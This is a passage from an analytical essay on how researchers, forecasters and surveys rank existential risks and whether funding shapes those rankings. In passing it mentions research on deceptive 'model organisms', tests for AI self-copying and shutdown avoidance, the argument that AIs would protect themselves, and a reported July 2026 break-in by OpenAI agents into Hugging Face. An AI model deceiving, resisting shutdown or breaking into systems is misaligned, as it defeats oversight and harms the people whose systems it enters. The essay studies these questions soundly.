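Nuclear war has no cluster, and Jehn and colleagues find its neglect in their own field striking. Yet it accounted for 67 of the 97 mentions of existential risks that Boyd and Wilson found in UN documents. They concluded that the UN was neglecting other dangers, including AI and synthetic biology. The difference may simply reflect the jobs of researchers and diplomats, since diplomats negotiate over weapons that governments already own.

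Jehn and colleagues think nuclear papers are missing from the collection because scholars studied nuclear war long before anyone used the term "existential risk", and never needed it. They explain the small number of papers on ecological collapse the same way. One of Jehn's own papers, on growing seaweed as food after a nuclear war, is missing because it contains neither phrase.

An earlier count supports this explanation. The forum post *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles* (FJehn, 2023) used a database of papers that a program had collected and people had then marked as relevant to existential risk. Alan Robock, Owen Toon and Charles Bardeen, all known for work on nuclear winter, ranked ninth, tenth and fifteenth. That database also has gaps. It contained only one paper by Jess Whittlestone, who works on AI policy, and a commenter pointed out that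 it made the University of Louisville look like the field's fifth most productive organisation.

Age can't be the whole explanation, though. Climate science is also an old field with its own vocabulary, and it has the second-largest cluster on a specific danger. Climate research may be so large that a cluster forms even if only a tiny fraction of its researchers use the term. Jehn and colleagues suggest instead that most of the cluster comes from existential-risk researchers writing about climate, but that doesn't explain why they wrote less about nuclear war.

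Papers in the food-security cluster also often cite nuclear war as a reason to study how people could eat if soot blocked the sun. Many of the field's most prolific authors belong to this cluster. Many of its researchers are preparing for the aftermath of a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, which is not clear from the cluster's name.

### Who writes and who gets cited

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and David Denkenberger of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) have published the most documents in the collection. Many of the other prolific authors work at those two organisations or at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, or used to work at the Future of Humanity Institute. A small group writes most of the papers in the founding-texts and food-security clusters, but not in the other clusters. If ALLFED closed, research on feeding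 people after a catastrophe could drop sharply even if nobody had decided that it mattered less. AI research has many more authors, so losing one group would barely reduce its output.

Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the publications. Sundaram and Mani get a similar figure of 64.8% from Scopus, compared with 3.4% for South America and 1.1% for Africa. About 75% of the authors are men, judging by first names, as are the ten most prolific. The food-security cluster is about 85% male, while the pandemic and biotechnology clusters are the closest to an even split. A donor who moves money from pandemic research to AI research will therefore probably give more of it to men, without intending to.

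The most cited authors are mostly different people. The most prominent works by citations and OpenAlex's relevance score are Bostrom's 2002 article; the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he edited with Milan Ćirković; and *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares the risks and judges which are greatest. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of AI, has more citations than any of them.

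These citations could reflect deference to Bostrom or Ord, but Jehn and colleagues suggest that people cite the founding texts for their definitions. This is plausible for the 2002 article. According to a second referee, it contains a single paragraph on AI risk, so citing it is poor evidence that someone has adopted Bostrom's views on AI.

Citations of *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice* more plausibly reflect deference, because the first book argues for the importance of a particular danger and the second ranks dangers. But people also cite books to criticise them, and a citation count does not separate criticism from deference. For example, in a discussion below a forum summary of the work by Jehn and colleagues, Vasco Grilo compares his own estimates with Ord's. He puts the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion, roughly a millionth of the figure he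 attributes to Ord.

Reading a few hundred passages that cite *The Precipice* could settle the question with fairly little work, but nobody seems to have done it. Some passages will take a definition from the book, some will dispute it, and some will repeat its probabilities as a reason for working on a risk. If most of those that repeat the probabilities offer no evidence of their own, the field would look more like the cascade model, in which later arrivals copy earlier ones.

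### How fast topics can change

In 2020, researchers in the field turned to pandemics but published fewer papers overall, while total scientific output did not fall. Jehn and colleagues suggest that some researchers set their papers aside to work on the pandemic outside academia. They cite a similar pattern in the life sciences, where the number of papers on COVID-19 rose rapidly and the number on all other topics fell.

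The change did not last. While tagging papers for the earlier database, FJehn had the impression that COVID-19 work fell in 2022 and that AI work rose. If the same people moved both times, existential-risk researchers change topic much more readily than the biomedical scientists Myers studied. But most papers in the pandemic cluster use "existential risk" loosely, for any grave danger, so many of the people writing them may have been public-health scholars who adopted the phrase for a year or two. The fall in total output is better evidence that established researchers moved, because an influx of newcomers would not have caused it.

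Even if researchers did move into pandemic research, their motive is unclear, because COVID-19 made that research more urgent, easier to fund and more likely to attract attention, all within a few months.

### Does money explain the AI share?

Philanthropic funding does not explain AI's lead in publications well, even though AI receives most of the philanthropic money for catastrophic risks. If papers followed Coefficient's spending, AI's share would be far above a quarter. The clusters' shares have also stayed fairly similar since about 2010, while AI-safety grants grew from almost nothing to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This stability is only approximate, since Jehn and colleagues say that attention to AI has intensified. FJehn guessed that AI made up around half of the 2022 papers he had tagged as relevant.

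However, these figures omit much of what the money pays for. Technical AI-safety researchers often publish on sites such as the AI Alignment Forum, and Jehn and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to collect this work, which found only a small fraction of it in academic outlets. AI's share of the field's output depends heavily on how much work is missing. The field published about 150 documents in 2023. If a quarter were on AI, that would be roughly 38, with 112 on everything else. The table shows how AI's share would change under invented assumptions about the missing work.

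| Assumption | AI documents | Other documents | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing is missing | 38 | 112 | 25% |
| Half the AI work is missing | 76 | 112 | 40% |
| Four-fifths of the AI work is missing | 190 | 112 | 63% |
| Half the AI work and 100 nuclear papers are missing | 76 | 212 | 26% |

AI's true share could therefore be well over half or close to the published figure. Until someone counts forum posts and nuclear papers by the same standard, the AI share is weak evidence for or against the influence of funding on researchers' priorities.

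Jehn and colleagues trace the emphasis on AI to the field's early years, when much of the work published as existential risk research gave AI a lot of attention. The second referee disagreed, noting that the 2008 book had only one chapter on AI and more on nuclear and natural risks. The referee thinks researchers came to focus on AI later, after studying it more. That would fit a common cause behind both the research focus and the funding. However, the referee gives no evidence that studying AI changed anyone's mind, and donors were arriving in the same years.

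Florian Jehn thinks money matters a great deal now. When he announced the publication in July 2025, he wrote that it felt "a bit like a requiem to the field". He said a large part of catastrophic-risk funding was going to AI, and that every researcher he had recently talked to who worked on other risks was worried. ALLFED was cutting many of its programmes and appealing for $800,000, less than half the average grant from Coefficient's AI fund that year. Jehn works on food security and has written with Denkenberger, so he isn't a neutral observer. His collection ends in July 2024, too early to show the effect of these cuts. If he is right, the number of food-security papers should fall noticeably over the next few years.

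Open Philanthropy paid for the review by Jehn and colleagues, which recommends more research on risks other than AI. One case proves little, but it illustrates that readers cannot tell what a paper concludes from the donor named in its acknowledgements.

### What counts as AI safety

Papers on "AI safety" are not necessarily about existential risk either. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers found by November 2023, nearly all of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as mislabelled examples that make a system less accurate. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including whether a system would let people correct it, which is a central worry for people who fear extinction. The search partly explains this result, because it looked for words beginning with "robust" and left out forums. Still, counting every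 AI-safety paper as a sign of concern about extinction would greatly overstate that concern.

AI ethics is a neighbouring field that concentrates on present harms, such as biased decisions about who gets a job. Some of its members argue that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined how often safety and ethics researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% contained only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and 9.5% both. They then linked the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers to their co-authors, and report that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same field.

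That figure probably exaggerates the divide. Each researcher's label came from their papers, so two researchers who had only ever published together would always be on the same side. Roytburg and Miller's percentages for each group also add up to 83.1% only if everyone counted belongs to one side or the other, yet 51% of these authors had used keywords from both lists.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two groups. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration arises because a few people in any such network have a great many co-authors. Their measure of distance is more informative, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connected within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled.

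The two groups are somewhat separate, though the headline figure overstates how much. This separation could help produce a belief effect, but it could equally result from people choosing colleagues who already agreed with them. Roytburg and Miller list separate funding among the things that sustain the divide, but they did not measure it. Co-authorship also misses some contact between the groups, since people can read and argue with each other for years without writing a paper together.

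### What AI companies publish

It is easier to see how money could influence research inside AI companies, where the employer chooses the projects and sells the product. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They then asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful.

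The largest category, with 31 papers, was improving human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed this as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend customers. Another 19 papers were on interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model, which could help companies comply with rules that require them to explain automated decisions. One paper was on "model organisms", systems that researchers build to misbehave so they can study deception and test remedies. None were on the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another, or on controlling a system that may be working against its developer.

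The evidence that incentives explain this pattern is less independent than it seems. Delaney and colleagues analysed incentives partly to compensate for research that companies keep private, so they did not set out to test whether incentives explain the published papers. They also did not consider the values of staff and managers. Human feedback may have attracted so many papers because it worked, or because these companies had the models and the money to try it at scale. If university researchers with no product to sell had published the same mix of papers in the same years, commercial incentives would be a poor explanation. The papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed do have a different mix, but the two reviews defined safety so differently that the contrast is weak evidence.

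Delaney and colleagues also predicted that companies would not gain much more incentive to study model organisms, interactions between AI systems, or systems that are safe by design, a forecast that someone could now check. Their count is more than two years old, and incentives have probably changed, particularly since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and gave developers a reason to study how agents behave in groups. If model-organism papers have multiplied without a similar commercial reason, staff convictions or scientific curiosity probably matter more than they assumed.

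### Why papers do not reveal motives

Publications show reasonably well which topics a defined group of people wrote about, and when. They can show that existential-risk researchers publish more on AI than on asteroids, or that an author switched subjects in 2021. They are less reliable for comparing AI with nuclear war, because researchers in the two fields use different words and publish in different places. Some research is never published, such as classified weapons work and companies' secret work on safety methods.

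Motive is even harder to infer from publications. A hypothetical researcher might publish four papers on nuclear war, win an AI grant in 2021 and then publish five papers on AI. The grant may have drawn her to the topic, or she may have become worried about AI in 2020 and applied for the grant because of that. Her nuclear funding may have run out, or her head of department may have asked her to move. Her publication list would be the same in every case. The order of events doesn't help, because the grant comes before the AI papers even if she changed her mind before both.

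Funding acknowledgements would help show whether grants draw researchers to a topic or go to people already working on it. If researchers who wrote about nuclear war before their first AI grant switched to AI more often than similar researchers whose applications narrowly failed, the money probably changed what they worked on. If nearly all the winners had been writing about AI for years, the better explanation would be that funders selected them for that work. Neither result would show which danger the researchers thought was greatest.

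## Surveys and forecasts of how different groups rank the risks

Surveys can show which danger researchers think is greatest, whereas publications show what they work on. But the answers depend on the wording of the question and on who agrees to take part. Surveys are most useful when people with different employers, funders and training answer the same question.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

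From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, existential risk in general or another relevant subject. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead.

Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams that debated the forecasts and wrote down their reasons. FRI rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. It could not check forecasts about 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so on long-run questions it asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored the closest predictions highest.

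All the figures are median probabilities by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. Hadshar reports the forecasts for AI, FRI's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports those for nuclear war, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports those for pathogens. The totals come from FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

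| Danger | Catastrophe: specialists | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| All causes | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

The specialists' columns do not show a ranking that any one person gave, because each row surveys different people. They were about 30 AI experts, 13 nuclear experts and, for pathogens, the seven biorisk experts who completed the closing survey. FRI did not ask for the probability of a climate catastrophe, so one of the four main dangers has no rank. The forecasts closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, and many participants may have changed their minds about AI since then.

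Superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of a catastrophe and AI the most likely cause of extinction. Someone could therefore present either as the superforecasters' top risk by choosing whether to define risk as catastrophe or extinction.

The two groups disagree much less about how AI compares with nuclear war than about the size of each risk. Superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and the specialists' figures give nearly the same ratio (3% to 0.55%). Few of the superforecasters had ties to effective altruism, the movement that backed AI-risk research early on. Only 9% had ever attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 42% of the experts, according to a passage from the Forecasting Research Institute's full report that a reader quoted below the institute's announcement. People without close ties to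 AI-safety funders therefore also rank AI above nuclear war as an extinction risk. The groups differ much more about how engineered pathogens compare with AI. Pathogens are a third as likely as AI to cause extinction on the specialists' figures, but about a fortieth as likely on the superforecasters'.

FRI also asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, between the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters gave nuclear war the largest share only in the closing survey, which asked them to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. Hadshar suggests they thought nuclear war deserved more money in total, but that AI was underfunded at the time. AI safety has far more money now, so people with the same beliefs might divide the $10,000 differently today.

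### Whether specialists exaggerate their own danger

If studying a danger for a living led people to exaggerate it, nuclear experts should give higher estimates of the risk from nuclear war than other experts. The Forecasting Research Institute published several groups' median estimates of this risk by 2100.

| Group | Nuclear catastrophe | Extinction from nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% |
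| General existential-risk experts | 7.24% | 0.7% |
| Experts in other fields | 8% | 0.19% |
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| College graduates, in a separate survey | 10% | 2% |

The nuclear experts' median for catastrophe was the same as that of experts who worked on other subjects. Their median for extinction was about three times that group's, though slightly below that of the general existential-risk experts. There were only 13 nuclear experts, so a few different recruits could have changed the extinction result. The catastrophe figures give no sign that nuclear experts exaggerate the risk from their own subject.

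Nuclear winter may explain why the groups disagree more about extinction. Killing nearly everyone with blasts alone is very hard, so the extinction estimate depends heavily on how much one trusts models of soot and failed harvests. One team in the tournament noted that most research on nuclear winter seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control. The team could not tell whether these researchers had started campaigning because their results were frightening, or whether their campaigning had influenced the results.

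Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pathogens. Competition for money does not easily explain this, since a researcher who wanted funding for AI safety would have a reason to play down rival dangers. It seems more likely that some people find catastrophes of all kinds more plausible than others do.

People with that outlook are more likely to study existential risk and to volunteer for a tournament about it. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a call for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited people to apply by answering questions about their views on existential risk. FRI also advertised to university departments and laboratories, but Williams warns that the 14 biorisk experts should not be treated as representative, partly because FRI had looked for some who were interested in existential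 risk. Eight of the 14 were graduate students.

Self-selection could produce a gap as large as the one over AI without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose a large group of equally well-informed people have a median estimate of 0.4% for extinction from AI, and about two-thirds of them are within a factor of ten of that figure. If everyone who puts the risk above 1% goes to work on it, and nobody else does, the median in the new field will be 3.5%, close to the AI experts' actual 3%. The spread is invented, but it is modest, because individual superforecasters in the tournament differed by many more orders of magnitude. The calculation does not show whether those who joined the field or those who stayed out were right.

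Neither bias nor expertise alone explains the biorisk experts' answers. Their median estimate for a catastrophe from natural pathogens was slightly below the superforecasters', which would be surprising if they wanted to make disease sound dangerous. Their median for extinction from engineered pathogens was 100 times as high as the superforecasters'. Yet when FRI asked how many bioweapon attacks would kill at least 100,000 people by 2050, the experts' median was zero, again below the superforecasters'. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific ways a catastrophe could begin. The experts may also have been thinking of a route the questions missed, such as an AI releasing a pathogen, or may have expected most of the danger to come after 2050.

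Differences between small groups also deserve caution because a change of sample or wording can easily produce a twofold gap. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a later study FRI did with the non-profit Open Nuclear Network, counted any nuclear war killing more than 10 million people as a catastrophe. The public put the chance of this by 2045 at 10%, experts at 5% and superforecasters at 1%. But superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given a 1.83% chance by 2050 to a nuclear catastrophe that would kill about 80 times as many people. Five extra years can't explain why the far worse event got the higher figure. The two studies used different people at different times, and both sets of superforecasters may have reasoned sensibly.

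The wording of a question can matter even more. FRI asked one group of college graduates for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, and another for the odds, alongside examples of very unlikely events. The second group's median was about a million times lower. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because experts had usually thought about the question before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems right, but participants had also read earlier estimates of AI risk as background material. Several of those were 5%, so the AI experts' 3% may not be wholly independent of them.

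### What argument changed

The tournament gave experts and superforecasters four months to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. If the gap between their forecasts existed because the experts knew more about AI, and the experts could explain what they knew, it should have narrowed.

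The four-month debate was less thorough than its length suggests. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One participant recalled losing motivation because feedback took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Others thought written comments between near-strangers were a poor way to discuss something so complicated. Slow feedback could preserve a gap between the two groups' forecasts even if one side had much better arguments.

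AI experts may know more than superforecasters about how soon advanced AI will arrive. To test whether differing views on timing explained the gap between the groups' forecasts, a closing survey asked participants to assume that AI able to cheaply replace human labour would exist by 2070. Among respondents, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the two medians fell from about nine to six. The comparison is rough because the wording of the questions changed slightly, but disagreement about timing seems to account for only a small part of the gap.

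The people best at predicting everyone else's answers gave lower estimates of the danger. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Hadshar notes that skill at predicting other people's forecasts may go with accuracy about the distant future, but nobody will know for decades. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so the score may partly measure how well forecasters know one another.

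The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. This is some evidence against dismissing the experts as alarmists or the superforecasters as too ignorant of the subjects to have useful opinions. It tells us less about the forecasts for 2100. If money or loyalty distorts people's judgement, the distortion is probably largest on questions where they will never have to face being proved wrong.

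### The worried and the unworried

FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a narrower subject. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts, while the worried participants were all experts.

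At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The discussion caused little of this small convergence. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

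The sceptics worked for a median of 80 hours and the worried for 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that the gap came from misunderstanding or lack of effort. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100, with the sceptics giving a 90% chance and the worried 88%.

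The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics reasoned from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group reasoned from the decline of large mammals after humans arrived. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery.

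Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics said real demonstrations would sway them more than theory. Asking the same 22 people again now would be worthwhile, since OpenAI's agents have broken into a real company's systems.

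Both the superforecasters who doubt AI risk and the safety researchers who fear it said they would learn a great deal from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues say this could reflect social pressure, but think it more likely that participants would take a respected colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. Under either explanation, both groups would be deferring to their peers.

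The worried group is a bad sample of AI experts because staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested some of its members, and other effective altruists suggested more. If the members share the funder's view of AI, the way they were selected could be the whole reason. But Open Philanthropy also paid for the sceptics to spend 80 hours each arguing that the fear behind its largest catastrophic-risk programme is exaggerated, and FRI published their estimates next to the others. This suggests that the funder wanted more than reassurance.

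### AI researchers' worries

Most people who build AI systems do not work on existential risk, and many have never been close to the donors who fund it. Cian O'Donovan, Jack Stilgoe and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, without giving them a list. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, a blog post about the results, 3% named existential risk, while the most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse in general (10%), misinformation (9%) and job losses (7%).

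The blog post's title misrepresents the 3%. Respondents named only their single greatest worry, so one who named misinformation may still have been quite worried about extinction. No answer came close to a majority. The order also depends on how the researchers at University College London sorted the answers. If they had combined malicious use with misuse in general, that category would have easily ranked first, with 21%. It would presumably include someone who wrote "terrorists using AI to make a virus", even if they feared extinction.

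In 2023, AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, asked them for the probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5%. This figure is an estimate of probability, while the 3% is a share of people, so both can be true. The same beliefs can also produce different answers depending on the question. A researcher might think AI has a 60% chance of badly damaging elections within five years and a 5% chance of ending humanity this century. If asked what worries her, she may well say elections. If asked for the chance of extinction, she will say 5%, and if asked which outcome does the most expected harm, she may say extinction.

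Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in a study published in 2025. According to Intelligibberish, the study found two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people could control and another that saw it as an agent they could not. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources, though 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts who knew the safety literature best tended to worry most.

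Reading about AI safety may make people worry more about AI, but people who already worry also have more reason to read about it. Someone who finds the first article absurd will not read more, and will then appear in the survey as both unworried and uninformed. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a random half of a sample the main arguments and objections, then asking everyone for their estimates a few months later. If reading made little difference, the link in Field's data would mostly reflect who chooses to read. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration learned the arguments thoroughly and stayed at about 0.1%, which gives some reason to expect a small effect, although FRI had chosen them because they disagreed.

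Self-interest could bias these researchers in either direction. An engineer whose salary depends on selling AI would find it convenient to believe that AI is safe, while a safety researcher would find it convenient to believe that AI is dangerous, and so might an engineer who likes to think her work is powerful enough to be dangerous. The likely bias differs from job to job, so a single median for "AI researchers" would obscure it. Separate results for companies, universities and non-profits would help, especially if they compared people doing similar technical work.

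### Choosing from a list

In the most detailed recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate a fixed list of 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can revise their own.

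The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the system's own goals. The experts thought these capabilities had a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as they were. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of doing so.

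False information ranks near the top here, much as it did in the University College London survey, but "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, was not among that survey's four most common answers. Such a race is more a cause of harm than a harm, and people asked what worries them may think of the harm itself unless a list reminds them of causes. The categories on a list also determine which dangers compete for responses. Weapons and dangerous capabilities overlap, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and a respondent who fears an AI-designed pathogen can reasonably rate both highly. If a survey allowed only one answer, she would have to choose between them, and each would look less important in the results.

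The two surveys differed in their respondents as well as their format. More than 4,000 AI researchers answered the first, while the second drew on a panel with many specialists in AI governance and safety. A fair test of the format's effect would give half of one group of researchers an open question and the other half a list, then compare their rankings.

The Delphi study's percentages also can't be compared directly with the tournament's, because the two define catastrophe differently. In the Delphi study, it could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The tournament required about 800 million deaths. An expert could consistently give 20% to the first and almost nothing to the second, since a cyberattack could cost $100 billion and kill nobody. Every item on the Delphi list is a risk from AI, so the ratings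 don't show how the experts would rank AI against nuclear war or a pandemic.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data, according to Saeri and colleagues. The study asked which parts of the economy were most vulnerable, which a bank would naturally want to know, and finance was among the three that experts named for most risks. There is no sign that the bank wanted a particular answer, but a funder can influence a survey through the questions it finds useful, even if it never alters the responses. Funders affected FRI's tournament more directly. They worried that a discussion of how pathogens could kill billions might give someone ideas, so FRI left catastrophic pandemics out of the main contest and asked about them only in separate surveys, with no debate. This was prudent, but it meant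 that participants did not debate one of the main dangers as they debated AI.

Many of the Delphi study's experts are also among its authors, so they received the same publication credit whatever they answered. The credit probably helped to recruit busy people, but it may also have attracted those who wanted their name on a paper about AI risk and put off some who think the subject is overblown. Anonymity removed the more obvious effect of status, because participants could not tell whether a comment came from a professor or a student. They could also see one another's reasons, which makes a cascade of copied answers less likely.

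### Curiosity, careers and other people's dangers

Some scientists may say little about catastrophic risk because they find the subject unpleasant or dull. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers in AI and biotechnology, most of them in the United States and many at or near the top of their fields. They recruited through their own contacts and then through the interviewees' contacts, so the sample isn't representative, and they don't claim it is.

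The most common attitude was an "engineering mindset", an overriding wish to understand and build things. One senior AI researcher said he would rather not think about policy because he found it "boring and distressing". An epidemiologist accepted that governing dangerous research was important but left it to people with a passion for it. Neither had concluded that the danger was small. If a survey asked them to rank the risks, their answers might reflect very little thought.

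Nathan and Hyams also found that career and other incentives strongly affect which research gets done. Some incentives discourage work that could add to catastrophic risk, while others unintentionally encourage it. But one interviewee thought scientists enjoy discovery enough to find a reason to continue almost any line of research, however dangerous. For such scientists, money would matter mostly as a way to keep doing what they already enjoy. This fits Myers's finding that scientists need a large grant to leave a topic, and suggests that a donor who wants their attention might do better to offer an interesting problem.

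When the interviewees did discuss threats to humanity, they often chose a field next to their own. One who had seen rules develop for DNA synthesis was amazed that protein design had none. Several presented themselves as exceptions among colleagues who cared only about the science. Pointing to a neighbouring field is the reverse of what specialists do when they exaggerate the danger they study. A nuclear-risk expert's work becomes more important if the danger is greater. But a protein designer who discovers that her work is dangerous may have to stop, so it's easier for her to notice that researchers in a neighbouring field should.

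### How involvement goes with rankings

Rethink Priorities, a research charity, has for years regularly surveyed effective altruists, a group close to the donors who fund much existential-risk research. AI was once well behind global poverty in these surveys but has come to rival it as the cause respondents favour most. Respondents more involved in effective altruism have tended to give AI higher priority than those less involved.

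Involvement may change people's rankings, or people who already care about AI may become more involved because many of the movement's jobs are in that area. The rise over time is just as ambiguous, because AI systems improved enormously over the same years, which could persuade people who have no contact with grantmakers. The survey is also voluntary, and people who left because they disliked the emphasis on AI are unlikely to fill it in. Comparing the same respondents' answers across rounds would help to separate these explanations.

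### Asking about money

None of these studies appears to have compared rankings by who funds the respondents' work. The tournament's question about effective altruism meetups comes closest, but attending a meetup is a poor proxy for receiving a grant. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their experts may have commercial or political interests in AI, but they reported the answers only in aggregate, so readers cannot tell whether a particular expert's ratings favoured her employer's interests.

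A better questionnaire would begin with an open question about the greatest dangers, before any list could suggest an answer. Respondents would then estimate the probability of death and extinction from each of the four main dangers, with identical wording for each and a random half answering in odds. Next, they would say how they would divide extra money and what they work on.

A survey should ask for each respondent's employer, main sources of salary and grants over the past five years, and any shares in AI companies. It should also ask about successful and rejected grant applications. Suppose 60% of a donor's grantees rank AI as the top risk, as do 58% of the applicants it rejected but only 25% of similar researchers who never applied. Most of the difference would then come from who applies. If only 30% of the rejected applicants ranked AI first, either the donor chose people who already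 agreed with it or its funding changed their minds. Distinguishing these would require the grantees' answers from before they were funded.

A survey should also ask respondents for two estimates of each risk, one based only on evidence they have examined themselves and one that takes other people's opinions into account. Suppose AI-safety staff and university computer scientists both put the chance of extinction from AI at 2% on their own evidence. If the safety staff moved to 10% after considering their peers' opinions and the computer scientists stayed at 2%, the gap would be due to deference. People can't separate the two estimates perfectly, especially after years in the same office, but most will know if they have never worked through the argument for a number they repeat.

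The hardest part of the survey would be reaching people who have left the field or never got funding. Conference lists and authorship records from several years ago would identify some of them. They have less reason than others to spend an hour on a questionnaire about existential risk, so its organisers should pay them, preferably with money from a funder that doesn't favour any particular risk.

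## Interviews, observation and insiders' accounts

A survey can record that a researcher ranks AI first among existential risks, but not how she came to that view or whether she privately holds a different one. People who have worked in the field or watched it closely can sometimes explain this, though they can't say how common their experience is. There are few such witnesses, and many came forward because they had a complaint. Most also earn their living from work whose funding depends on how important one of these risks seems. Their accounts are most convincing when they go against the witness's own interest, or when someone on the other side of the argument accepts them.

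### How a community passes on its ranking

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, April 2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, studies AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. It covers four of the group's activities, namely career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) in a podcast interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had been aware of this close-knit group since graduate school at Berkeley. She said that when Sam Bankman-Fried's money began to reach it in 2022, she wanted to see what would happen.

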